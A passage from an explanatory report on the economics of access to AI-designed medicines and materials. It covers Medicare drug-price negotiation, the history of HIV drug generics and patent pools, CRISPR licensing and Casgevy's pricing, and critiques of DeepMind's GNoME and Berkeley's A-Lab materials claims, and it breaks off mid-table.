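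The first ten negotiated prices took effect on 1 January 2026. They were 38% to 79% below the 2023 list prices, but the government estimated that they would have cut Medicare's net spending on these drugs in 2023 by only 22%, or $6 billion. Most of the difference reflects rebates that Medicare's insurers were already getting. The price of the diabetes pill Januvia, for example, fell from a list price of $527 a month to $113, but the drug already had several close rivals and large rebates.

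Competing drugs affect Medicare's price negotiations because officials base their first offer on the net prices of alternative treatments. If AI leads to more approved drugs for a disease, Medicare should be able to make a lower first offer. The next 15 negotiated prices, including $274 a month for semaglutide, take effect in January 2027.

### The effect on future research

Drug companies argue that lower prices will mean fewer new drugs. Some effect is very likely. The economists Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood found that after Medicare began covering prescriptions in 2006, companies started more trials of the kinds of drugs that older people use most. The size of the effect is disputed.

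In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Inflation Reduction Act would prevent about 13 of the 1,300 new drugs the office expected over the next 30 years. In 2021 Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie had estimated that a similar bill would prevent 135 by 2039. They assumed that industry revenue would fall by 12% and research spending by 18.5%. Research spending would therefore fall by about 1.5% for every 1% of lost revenue, compared with 0.45% in a Budget Office model.

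| Fall in worldwide revenue | Fewer new drugs, if the response is 0.45% | If it is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 12% | 5.4% | 18% |

The size of the revenue loss therefore matters even more than the response to it. Medicare's first $6 billion in cuts is a small part of worldwide drug revenue of well over $1 trillion a year, but the programme grows every year, and the November 2025 deals with Lilly and Novo add to the cuts. Neither forecast can be checked against approvals yet, because drugs approved now entered development long before the law. Investment in biotechnology fell around 2022, but interest rates rose sharply at the same time.

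How the cuts fall across drugs may matter as much as their total. Medicare's prices can apply nine years after approval for a small-molecule drug, but only after 13 years for a biological one. Companies call this the "pill penalty" and say it pushes investment towards biological drugs. If they are right, the gap would discourage AI-designed pills such as rentosertib and favour biological drugs, which stay more expensive after their patents expire.

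China's experience shows that low prices at home need not stop a company from doing new research. Akeso, which makes one of the ten PD-1 drugs, later developed ivonescimab, an antibody that blocks PD-1 and a second target. In a Chinese trial reported in 2024, it kept lung cancer from progressing for about 11 months, compared with about six for pembrolizumab. But an American company had already paid Akeso $500 million upfront for rights to the drug in the United States and other markets. If every country paid Chinese prices, that payment would probably have been much smaller.

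## HIV antiretrovirals, 1996 to 2026

In 1996 researchers announced that a combination of antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, could turn a fatal infection into a chronic one. In 2000 a year's supply still cost $10,000 to $15,000, and only one in a thousand Africans with HIV was getting it, according to 't Hoen, Berger and colleagues' *Driving a decade of change* (2011). Today 32.1 million people take the drugs. *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the latest global update from UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV programme, reports that 29 million of them live in developing countries.

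| Year | Lowest yearly price of a standard combination | People on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000 to $15,000 | 611,000 worldwide |
| 2010 | $67 | Over 5 million in developing countries |
| 2017 | $75, for a newer and better combination | 21.7 million worldwide |
| 2026 | Under $45 (2023 price) | 32.1 million worldwide |

The worldwide totals for 2000 and 2017 come from Burrone, Gotham and colleagues' *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* (2019). In 2010, 14 years after the breakthrough, only about a third of people in developing countries who urgently needed treatment were getting it. AI's health benefits would have to spread much faster than this for half of them to reach the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years, as Amodei guesses they could.

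It is hard to say how many people died because of the delay. By United Nations estimates, AIDS deaths peaked at about 2.1 million in 2004, compared with 570,000 last year. High prices were only one obstacle. In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that South Africa lost more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005 because its government was slow to offer treatment. They compared what the government did with a programme that, by 2005, would have reached about half the people who needed the drugs. President Thabo Mbeki had questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government restricted the use of nevirapine, which protects babies from catching HIV from their mothers, even though the manufacturer had offered it free.

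### Making copies legal

Indian companies could copy HIV drugs because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. They could also improve on the originals by combining them. Many patients in poor countries took stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine, and in rich countries three different companies controlled the patents on them. Indian firms put all three drugs into one pill, which was easier to take and to ship. Americans had to wait until 2006 for a pill that combined three drugs from different patent holders.

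In early 2001 one of the Indian firms, Cipla, offered the three-drug combination to any country for $350 per patient per year. Brand companies had started giving discounts the year before, but only to certain countries and after separate negotiations. Their lowest published price for the same drugs was about $1,000.

Cipla's offer did not help countries where patents made the copies illegal. In South Africa, a patent kept out generic stavudine, which cost 34 times less than the brand-name version. Yale University, whose researchers had developed the drug, owned the patent and had licensed it to Bristol Myers Squibb. After students and researchers protested in 2001, Yale renegotiated the licence so that developing countries could use generics.

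The legal problem was getting worse because the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement known as TRIPS required many developing countries to start granting patents on medicines. South Africa had passed a law in 1997 to make cheap medicines easier to obtain. In 1998, 41 drug companies and their trade body sued the government, claiming the law violated both TRIPS and the constitution. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' movement, intervened in the case and campaigned against it. The companies dropped the suit in April 2001 after a worldwide outcry.

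That November, WTO members agreed in the Doha Declaration that governments could interpret TRIPS in a way that protects public health and promotes access to medicines. The declaration made it safer for poor countries to use powers they already had. The most important was the *compulsory licence*, by which a government lets someone other than the patent holder make or import a product in return for paying the holder. Rich countries had used such licences for years, and Canada alone granted 613 for medicines between 1969 and 1992. Poorer countries had worried that their trading partners would retaliate if they did the same.

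By 2011, 17 low- and middle-income countries had issued compulsory or similar licences for HIV drugs. Another 26 of the poorest countries had authorised imports under a provision of the Doha declaration that let them delay enforcing drug patents. In 2007, Merck was charging Brazil $1.59 a day for the HIV drug efavirenz and offered a 30% discount. The government instead issued a compulsory licence and imported Indian copies for about 45 cents a day.

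Most poor countries had no factories that could make HIV drugs, so a licence was useful only if a company abroad could legally export to them. WTO members created a procedure for this in 2003, which 't Hoen and colleagues call "deeply flawed". Rwanda used it to buy HIV pills from Canada in 2008, but hardly any other country has. In practice, poor countries relied on Indian companies, which could still make and export the older drugs without a licence.

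### Paying for the drugs

Cipla's combination cost about a dollar a day, which was all that many of the people who needed it had to live on. Most of the money for treatment in the poorest countries came from two new donors. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools contributions from governments and charities, began work in 2002. President George W. Bush announced the American programme, PEPFAR, in 2003 and promised $15 billion over five years.

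Donors also needed to know that the copies were good. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a *prequalification* programme, which inspects factories and reviews evidence on quality, so that countries without a strong regulator can rely on its assessment. The US FDA began giving "tentative approval" to generics that met its standards but that patents kept off the US market. Generics then rose from 15% of the HIV drugs PEPFAR bought in 2005 to 89% in 2008, saving PEPFAR an estimated $323 million over four years.

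Buyers also tried to get lower prices by pooling their orders. A 2009 study by Brenda Waning and colleagues examined purchases of 24 HIV products and found that large orders were no cheaper than small ones for 19 of them. Agreements that the Clinton Foundation negotiated with manufacturers worked better, lowering the prices of nine of 13 generics by 6% to 36%. A later study by Dubois and colleagues, however, found that centralised buying reduces drug prices in poorer countries. Even a 36% saving is small compared with the difference between Cipla's $350 and the brand companies' $1,000.

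### Patents, competition and money

Brand companies, under public pressure and expecting Indian competition, discounted HIV treatment from at least $10,000 to about $1,000. Cipla's offer lowered the price to $350, and competition among generic makers and larger sales had lowered it to $67 by 2010.

| Yearly price per patient | Patients that $100 million would supply with drugs |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10,000 |
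| $1,000 | 100,000 |
| $350 | 286,000 |
| $67 | 1.5 million |

The brand companies' discounts account for about 90% of the price fall in dollars. For a health ministry with a fixed budget, the number of patients it can supply is a more useful measure. The discounts raised that number tenfold, and generics raised it another fifteenfold.

Weak patent protection lowered the price by allowing generic makers to compete, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between the two. Brazil's early treatment programme gives some idea of what happened without competition, since at one point three patented medicines out of 17 took up 75% of its drug budget.

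Donors could not have paid for mass treatment at the original price. PEPFAR's $15 billion came to $3 billion a year, enough to buy drugs for 300,000 people at $10,000 each. Drugs for the five million people on treatment in 2010 would have cost $50 billion a year at that price, but about $335 million at $67 per person.

Cheap generics would not have been enough without donors, either. Suppose tests, staff and clinics cost $200 a year for each patient. Then $1 billion would cover a year of treatment for about 98,000 people if the drugs cost $10,000 a year, 1.8 million if they cost $350, 3.7 million if they cost $67, and only 5 million if they were free. Once a drug is cheap, delivery makes up more of the cost of treatment, so further price cuts achieve less.

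In a 2012 study, Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford compared adult death rates in nine African countries where PEPFAR, the American programme, concentrated its spending with those in 18 others. They estimated that PEPFAR prevented about 740,000 deaths between 2004 and 2008. Generics were spreading in both groups, so the comparison is reasonably good evidence that donor money had an effect of its own. But PEPFAR did not choose its countries at random, and those it chose may have been better prepared to run treatment programmes.

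### The Medicines Patent Pool

When India began granting patents on medicines in 2005, its companies could no longer freely copy new drugs. The Indian parliament set strict standards for these patents and let anyone oppose an application, and patients' groups successfully opposed applications for several HIV drugs. For drugs that did get patents, generic makers increasingly relied on voluntary licences from the patent holders. Patent holders sometimes granted these under pressure, as when GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim widened their licences in South Africa to settle a complaint to the competition authorities.

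The Medicines Patent Pool, which the global health agency Unitaid helped set up in 2010, makes such licences easier to arrange. A patent holder allows the pool to license a drug to any qualified generic maker, for sale in a fixed list of up to 131 countries. Over 60% of the pool's licences are royalty-free. In about 30%, the generic maker pays the patent holder a royalty, typically 5% of sales.

Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, studied the Medicines Patent Pool's effects on 173 products in 129 countries. The pool might have picked drugs that generic makers already wanted, so the study also compared its drugs with others it had tried and failed to include. This comparison found similar effects on licensing.

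| For a given drug and country | Outside the pool | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generic maker has a licence | 11% | 84% |
| Chance that a licence leads to a launch | 62% | 12% |
| Overall chance of a launch by a licensed maker | 7% | 10% |

The Medicines Patent Pool made licences far more common but had only a small effect on the number of drugs that generic makers launched. This is largely because a company that wants to sell in one country has to take a licence for a whole list of countries, and it may never enter most of them.

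Brand companies were also less likely to launch a drug in a country once the pool covered it. For the first few years, any version of the drug was slightly less likely to be on sale there. After about four years, sales volumes were 61% higher than they would otherwise have been, while total spending hardly changed, which implies the average price fell by nearly 40%. These results come from only 32 countries, mostly outside sub-Saharan Africa, so they are weak evidence about the region with the most HIV patients. Galasso and Schankerman still estimate, very conservatively, that the benefits exceeded the pool's running costs.

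The economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang concluded in The Conversation that the pool widened access to generics without weakening companies' incentives to innovate. This is plausible, because drug companies earn little from new HIV medicines in the countries the pool covers. Her finding doesn't show that they would react the same way to licences covering Brazil or China.

Even when manufacturers got licences quickly, generic drugs used to take years to reach patients. The HIV drug dolutegravir entered the Medicines Patent Pool in April 2014, and Cipla and Mylan had both taken licences by July. They then had to develop their versions and get them through quality review, and they shipped nothing to developing countries before spring 2017.

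### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection from Gilead, prevents nearly all HIV infections in people who receive it. The FDA approved it for this use in June 2025, and Gilead set an American list price of about $28,000 a year. Generic makers have agreed to charge $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries. Researchers led by Andrew Hill, a specialist in drug production costs, estimated that companies could make a year's supply for about $25 if five to ten million people used it. The American price is about 700 times the generic price and is almost unrelated to the cost of production.

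Gilead gave six generic makers royalty-free licences for lenacapavir eight months before the drug was approved for HIV prevention, according to ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026). One of them, Dr. Reddy's, won tentative FDA approval for its version only 16 months after the original was approved. allAfrica's *U.S. FDA Approves First Generic Injectable Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention* (2026) reports that Unitaid and its partners gave the company money and technical and regulatory support in return for an early commitment to the $40 price.

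The first generic doses reached Zambia on 25 November 2026. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) expected another delivery in Uganda within days and one in Zimbabwe in early 2027. XOL Africa's *Hetero begins African rollout of generic HIV prevention drug lenacapavir* (2026) reports that Hetero, another licensed maker, has begun shipping an initial 300,000 vials to the same three countries. If Hetero's version uses two vials per dose, as Gilead's does, that is enough to protect 75,000 people for a year.

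Gilead's licences leave out Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, although people in all four countries took part in the trials. Companies often want to keep countries like these as commercial markets. Galasso and Schankerman found that the patent pool's licences covered 56% of cases just below the World Bank's income threshold for "upper-middle-income" status and 18% of those just above it. The excluded countries can still negotiate with Gilead or consider a compulsory licence like the one Brazil issued for efavirenz. Price has also been a problem in South Africa, which the licences cover, as Cullinan (2026) described in *South Africa Grapples With The Promise And Price Of Injectable Lenacapavir* in August, before any generics had arrived.

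The bigger threat is a lack of money to deliver the drug. In January 2025 the American government froze most foreign aid. It soon let HIV treatment resume but limited its support for preventive drugs mainly to pregnant and breastfeeding women. International HIV aid fell by 18% that year. In the countries that reported figures, about 446,000 fewer people got preventive drugs than in 2024, according to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026). Use of preventive drugs fell by 59% among sex workers and by 58% among people who inject drugs, two of the groups at greatest risk.

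At $40 per person, a year of generic lenacapavir for 446,000 people would cost about $18 million. HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries are $4.3 billion short. Even if the drug were free, most of that gap would remain. Zambia, the first country to receive the generic, relies on foreign donors for all its reported spending on HIV prevention, and external funding provides up to 98% of Nigeria's total HIV resources.

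By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) describes demand as far greater than Gilead's supply. Generics should ease the shortage, but they won't replace the outreach workers and community groups that used to find people at risk, many of which have lost their funding. Existing programmes still give some protection to most people who were already on treatment, but fewer people are getting tested or starting treatment.

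### Conditions that may not recur

HIV was common enough in rich countries for sales there to support the research. US sales alone earned drugmakers tens of billions of dollars, even though Philipson and Jena put the companies' share of the drugs' value at only about 5%. Gilead can give away its rights in 120 countries because it expects to earn its money elsewhere. A disease that affects mainly poor people offers no such market. Of the 1,556 new drugs launched between 1975 and 2004, only 20 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which together caused about 12% of the global disease burden.

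The first HIV drugs also reached India before its patent law changed. The owner of a new AI-designed drug can now apply for an Indian patent, and if India grants it, generic makers will need the owner's permission or a compulsory licence. Gilead's early licences show that an owner may give permission quickly but can choose which countries benefit.

The original HIV drugs were pills that many factories could make. Lenacapavir is harder to make, and it is encouraging that generic makers copied it quickly, although donors shared the cost and the risk. Antibodies and gene therapies would be harder still. HIV treatment also gives generic makers a large, predictable market that a treatment for a rare disease would lack, because tens of millions of people take similar drugs every day.

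Patients did much to bring about the change through protests, lawsuits and patent challenges. Their campaign gained force because a single epidemic was killing young adults, and governments responded with an unusual amount of money. People with cancer or diabetes in poor countries have had nothing comparable, and treatment there is often unavailable even when the drugs' patents have expired.

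## CRISPR licensing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR is a closer precedent for AI than HIV drugs are, because it made a difficult design task cheap for anyone trying to develop a treatment. HIV drugs were already finished products when the fight over access to them began.

CRISPR-Cas9 lets scientists cut DNA at a place they choose. A short strand of RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA about 20 letters long, and the protein cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, often disabling the gene. Older tools required a new protein for every target, and one could cost $5,000 or more. CRISPR uses the same protein each time and needs only a new guide. The journal *Nature* reported in 2015 that the ingredients could cost as little as $30.

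### The patent fight

In May 2012 the University of California applied for a patent on work by Jennifer Doudna at Berkeley and Emmanuelle Charpentier, then at Umeå University in Sweden. They had shown that they could direct Cas9 to cut DNA in a test tube, and they later shared a Nobel Prize for it. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, where Feng Zhang worked, applied seven months later for patents on using CRISPR in eukaryotic cells, the kind that make up people, animals and plants. Broad paid for a faster review and got its first patent in April 2014.

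American law at the time gave a patent to the first to invent, even if someone else had filed first. The two sides have been arguing for a decade about which of them invented first.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | The Federal Circuit rules that the two sides claimed separate inventions, so Broad keeps its patents |
| February 2022 | In a second case, the Patent Office's appeal board finds that Broad was first in eukaryotic cells |
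| May 2025 | The Federal Circuit finds that the board used the wrong legal test and orders it to reconsider |
| March 2026 | The board again decides for Broad |

The second case depends on conception, the same legal concept that decides who invented an AI-designed molecule. Broad had CRISPR working in eukaryotic cells by 5 October 2012, so California had to prove that its scientists had the complete idea before then. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Vacates CRISPR Ruling for Broad Institute Due to PTAB Error* (2025) explains that the board had wrongly required them to know that their idea would work. They needed only a "definite and permanent idea" that someone of ordinary skill could put into practice without extensive experiments.

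The board then applied that test and still ruled against California. According to the law firm WSGR, the board found that the 2012 experiments showed continuing uncertainty and that the outside laboratories that got CRISPR working had more than ordinary skill. Noonan (2026) pointed out in *The Decision on Priority* that the board held no oral hearing, despite the appeal court's sharply worded opinion.

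The ruling may not settle who owns CRISPR. Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP* notes that two other claimants, Sigma-Aldrich and the South Korean company ToolGen, can now renew their challenges to Broad. WSGR expects the disputes could take several more years. Applicants who win get back the patent time they lost in these proceedings, so a late winner could still charge for CRISPR after Broad's patents expire.

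California also holds broader CRISPR patents that this case does not affect. Doudna once said that Broad had a patent on green tennis balls while her side would have one on all tennis balls. A company that wants to edit human cells may therefore need permission from both. The European Patent Office revoked one of Broad's main patents over a fault in its application, and California's side gave up two of its own European patents in 2024.

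### Exclusive licences for treatments

The universities and inventors licensed most of the rights to use CRISPR in human treatments to start-ups that the scientists had helped found. The Broad Institute and its partners licensed theirs to Editas, and Charpentier licensed hers to CRISPR Therapeutics. The University of California licensed its rights to Caribou, which sublicensed those for human treatments to Intellia.

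In a 2017 article in *Science*, the law professors Jorge Contreras and Jacob Sherkow called such companies "surrogates", because they had taken over the universities' job of deciding who else could use the patents. People have about 20,000 genes, and a start-up can afford to work on only a few of them. Contreras and Sherkow warned that exclusive rights covering all the others could create a bottleneck in developing treatments.

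Broad replied that investors would not pay to turn CRISPR into safe treatments without exclusive rights. It had also arranged that, after an initial period, another company could ask for a licence to work on a gene that Editas was not pursuing. This answers part of the criticism, but a rival would have to reveal its plans when it asked.

Exclusive rights may not have been the only option. Stanford University and the University of California had earlier patented the basic method of splicing genes into bacteria and licensed it to anyone who would pay. By the time the patents expired in 1997, 468 companies had licensed the method and sold about $35 billion of products, earning the universities $255 million, or 0.7% of sales. But that method was quickly useful for making known proteins such as insulin, whereas CRISPR treatments needed years of risky development before anyone could sell one.

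Owning the tool doesn't guarantee a successful treatment. Editas developed its own therapy for sickle cell disease, failed to find a partner to help pay for it, and dropped it in late 2024. By then Editas was collecting fees from a competing treatment.

### Free sharing for research

Academic scientists had much easier access. Zhang, Doudna and many others sent their CRISPR plasmids to Addgene, a non-profit that stores them for other researchers. These small rings of DNA carry the instructions for making Cas9 and its guides. For years Addgene charged about $65 for each plasmid. By 2018 it had sent out more than 100,000 CRISPR plasmids, and any laboratory that received one could grow more copies in bacteria.

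The patent holders let universities and other non-profits use CRISPR for research without paying. Researchers therefore got most of the benefit of cheap design within a few years, while the ownership dispute continued. Companies had to negotiate licenses, but many started projects anyway.

### Why Casgevy costs so much

In late 2023 Britain and then the United States approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment. It treats severe sickle cell disease, in which misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels and cause extreme pain, and a form of beta thalassemia that requires regular transfusions. Vertex, which sells Casgevy, set the American price at $2.2 million.

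The design is the same for every patient. One guide directs Cas9 to a DNA switch that normally turns off fetal haemoglobin, a form of the oxygen-carrying protein that people make before birth. Cutting the switch turns production back on. But each patient needs a separate batch, made from their own cells:

1. *Collection.* Doctors give the patient drugs that move stem cells from the bone marrow into the blood, and a machine filters them out over several days. Many patients have to come back for another round.
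2. *Editing.* A specialised factory edits the cells, tests them and freezes them. This can take up to six months.
3. *Chemotherapy.* The hospital destroys the patient's remaining marrow stem cells to make room for the edited ones. The drug can cause infertility.
4. *Infusion and recovery.* The patient receives the edited cells and stays in hospital for about four to six weeks while they start making blood.

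The $2.2 million price doesn't include the hospital's work. Vertex doesn't publish what it costs to make a batch, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price is profit. Generic competition can cut the price of a pill by 95%, but the end of the patents is unlikely to do the same for this treatment, because a rival would also need factories and trained hospitals and would have to make a new batch for every patient.

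Competition has not lowered the price much so far. On the day the FDA approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease, it also approved Lyfgenia, a gene therapy that doesn't use CRISPR. Its maker, bluebird bio, charged $3.1 million. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, had estimated that either treatment would be worth between $1.35 million and $2.05 million. By that estimate, Casgevy's list price would leave buyers with no surplus, although patients could still gain a great deal.

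### Patients and payment deals

Treatment began slowly. By autumn 2025, nearly 300 patients had been referred to treatment centres and about 165 had finished a first cell collection, but only 39 had received their edited cells (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2025). A year later, more than 750 had started treatment, according to *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026). It also reports about 200 infusions in the third quarter, but that is probably the total since launch, because Casgevy's sales of $99 million for the quarter would cover only 45 patients at the American price.

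About half of Americans with sickle cell disease have Medicaid. The federal government negotiated with both manufacturers on behalf of the states, and 33 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico joined the resulting programme. Their discounts depend partly on how well the treatment works, so the companies carry some of the risk that it fails. The discount amounts are confidential.

England's NHS also gets a confidential discount on Casgevy's list price of about £1.65 million. When it agreed in January 2025 to pay for the treatment for sickle cell disease, it expected to treat about 50 people a year. *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* (Pinching, 2026) reported in November that a new agreement covers children aged 5 to 11. In the United States, the FDA has approved the treatment for patients aged two and older, which CRISPR Therapeutics (2026) says could make about 5,500 more patients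 eligible.

Regulators have approved Casgevy in 39 countries, all in North America, Europe and the Middle East. Most people with sickle cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals can do the stem cell transplant that Casgevy requires. So a free patent licence would help them much less than Gilead's licences for lenacapavir help people at risk of HIV.

### What the tool's owners have earned

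Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics developed Casgevy mainly under rights from Charpentier. But Broad held the winning US claim to CRISPR in human cells, so days after the American approval in December 2023, Vertex took a licence from Editas. Vertex agreed to pay $50 million upfront, up to $50 million more if certain conditions were met, and between $10 million and $40 million a year until 2034. Editas has to share this income with Broad and Harvard. In 2024, Editas sold most of its remaining share to DRI Healthcare, an investment company, for $57 million.

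At the latest quarter's rate, Casgevy's sales come to almost $400 million a year. The yearly licence fee would be between 2.5% and 10% of that. The fee can't exceed $40 million, so it would be at most 2% of sales if they reached $2 billion. Vertex could therefore keep most of the benefit of any growth in sales, after paying CRISPR Therapeutics its share.

CRISPR Therapeutics has earned far more than Editas, mostly by selling part of its stake in the treatment Casgevy to Vertex. In 2021 Vertex paid $900 million to take the lead on the project and raise its share of the profits from 50% to 60%. It paid another $200 million when Casgevy was approved. The two payments total $1.1 billion, about five times Casgevy's sales of roughly $218 million in the first nine months of 2026.

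There may not be any profits to share yet. Casgevy had sales of $76 million in the second quarter of 2026, but CRISPR Therapeutics still reported a net collaboration cost of $40.3 million and a company-wide loss of $91 million. If the collaboration cost was 40% of the project's loss, the project lost about $100 million in three months. Some of the spending was on trials and launches in new countries, so the treatment could still become profitable.

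Investors valued CRISPR Therapeutics at $4.83 billion on 2 November, according to Byerly's *CRISPR Therapeutics (NASDAQ:CRSP) Announces Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.11 EPS* (2026). In June the company held $2.36 billion in cash and securities, almost half that value, some of it borrowed. Vertex was worth about $135 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Drops 4.3% After Q3 Earnings Filing* (2026), but very little of that is a return on CRISPR. In the third quarter, Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs brought in 33 times as much revenue as Casgevy.

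These returns are modest for a tool that changed biology so much, and they fit Teece's theory that profit goes to whoever owns scarce complementary assets. Vertex had factories, money for late trials, and staff to negotiate with governments. However, the sales figures so far include only one CRISPR treatment. Several companies are testing treatments that edit cells inside the body, which would remove the need for cell collection and chemotherapy and let a factory make many doses at once. If they work, sales could grow much faster than costs.

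### A treatment for one baby

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed for him alone. KJ was born with severe CPS1 deficiency, a rare disorder in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with the disorder die in infancy. The doctors used a base editor, a version of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA, and packed it in tiny fat particles that carry it to the liver. The team took about six months to design the treatment, test it and get the FDA's permission.

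KJ received three doses. He was then able to eat more protein and take less medicine, and he went home that June. The result is very encouraging, but it comes from one child, and doctors will have to follow him for years to know how well the treatment has worked.

One of his doctors, Kiran Musunuru, said the cost was not far from that of a liver transplant, which is more than $800,000. The full cost was probably higher, because several companies supplied materials or work free or at a discount. Choosing the guide was a very small part of the cost, since the team also had to make the editor to medical standards and test it in cells and animals.

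Many of those tests could serve more than one patient. Two children with different mutations might need different guides but could use the same editor and fat particles. In November 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then its head of biological products, proposed an approval route based on this idea, the "plausible mechanism" pathway. A developer would have to show that a known genetic fault causes the disease, that the treatment corrects the fault, and that patients then do better than expected. After several successes in a row, the FDA could approve the developer's general method, so the next patient would not need a separate trial.

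Suppose that making one patient's dose costs $500,000 and the safety studies cost $5 million. If every patient needs new studies, each treatment costs $5.5 million. If 50 patients can share the studies, the cost per patient falls by 89%, to $600,000. Sharing them among more patients can't bring the cost below $500,000 unless manufacturing also becomes cheaper. In this example, changing the FDA's rules to allow sharing would save far more than making the design free, which would save almost nothing.

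Insurers could get most of that saving if several hospitals or companies offered the service. If one company controlled the only good way to deliver editors to an organ, it could charge close to what each treatment was worth, even if anyone could design the editor for $30.

### How an AI model differs from a patented method

Broad could charge for Casgevy because Vertex uses Cas9 every time it makes a batch. But nothing in a molecule shows that an AI model helped to design it, and even a patent on the design method would probably not give its owner a claim on the drug. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that a drug is not "made by" a patented screening method that helped to find it. An AI company that wants a share of later sales therefore has to secure it by contract before the customer has the molecule.

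A patent also stops people who invent the same thing independently, which is why the parties to the CRISPR dispute spent so much on legal fees. An AI company generally can't stop a rival from training a model that does the same job. If several good models compete, their owners may earn even less from each drug than the CRISPR patent holders have.

AI companies have more control over research use than CRISPR's patent holders do. CRISPR's inventors had to publish how it worked to get their patents, and laboratories could copy the plasmids. An AI company can keep its model on its own computers, charge universities for every use and withdraw access later. DeepMind chose to give AlphaFold's predictions away, but nothing requires the owner of the next model to do the same. A company can also keep a model secret for longer than a patent would last, although a rival's newer model may make the secret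 worthless long before then.

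## AI-designed materials and the firms that manufacture at scale

DeepMind gave away its best-known work on materials too. In November 2023 it published a list of about 380,000 crystals that its GNoME system predicted would be stable. The list's history gives some idea of how much free designs are worth to a company that wants to make a better battery or magnet.

### GNoME's predictions

GNoME starts from known crystals and changes them, for example by swapping one element for another. A neural network estimates the energy of each new structure, and a slower physics calculation checks the most promising ones. The results then become training data for the network. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds.

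Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, report that the share of GNoME's picks that passed the physics calculation rose from under 6% to over 80% in six rounds. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with everything in earlier databases, and 381,000 of them still looked stable when also compared with each other. The public list has since grown to 554,054 entries because DeepMind relaxed its cut-off, according to *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026).

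The 80% success rate comes from simulation. The best laboratory evidence in the GNoME paper is that other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds on the list that were new, credible and useful. They traced the structure of each of ten randomly chosen entries to a known compound. About 11% of the entries contain highly radioactive elements that can't be used in ordinary products. One of these elements, actinium, is so rare that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

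The most common fault they found was assigning similar elements to separate, fixed positions in the crystal. One entry does this with terbium and samarium ions, which have the same charge and are nearly the same size. In a real furnace, such ions would almost certainly mix at random, and the product would be a variant of a known compound. The physics calculation misses this because it describes a crystal at absolute zero, where heat doesn't scramble the atoms. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) examines 23 GNoME entries that had failed a plausibility test. In 18 of them, the predicted arrangement had too small an energy advantage to survive at room temperature. That proportion doesn't apply to the whole list, because these entries had already failed a test.

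DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, "We stand by all claims" in the paper, and said it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) provides some support for this. In a published subset of 5,000 GNoME entries, only 3.6% used a set of elements that also appeared in the main database of experimental crystals after 1980. But adding a third rare-earth metal to a compound that already contains two also creates a new set of elements, and the resulting material may not be usefully different.

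### The A-Lab

A robotic laboratory at Berkeley, the A-Lab, seemed to show that machines could also make the predicted compounds. Its robots mix powders, heat them and take an X-ray pattern of the product. Software identifies the compounds from the pattern and picks another recipe if the target isn't among them. In November 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

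Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials in which elements mix at random, which the software had misidentified as ordered versions. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds fit the X-ray pattern better.

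The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) partly conceded in a formal *Author Correction*, saying that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 compounds and called four inconclusive. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. A later check, *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026), found that disordered versions of 22 of 35 A-Lab products had already been reported.

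The A-Lab's robots worked well, and its main weakness was in interpreting the results. The robots tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% produced the target, so synthesis may get cheaper along with design.

### A test of 34 predictions

The best recent test of predicted compounds comes from the University of Florida. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases, not including GNoME, list as stable or nearly so (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, which is fast and cheap.

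| Result | Targets |
|---|---|
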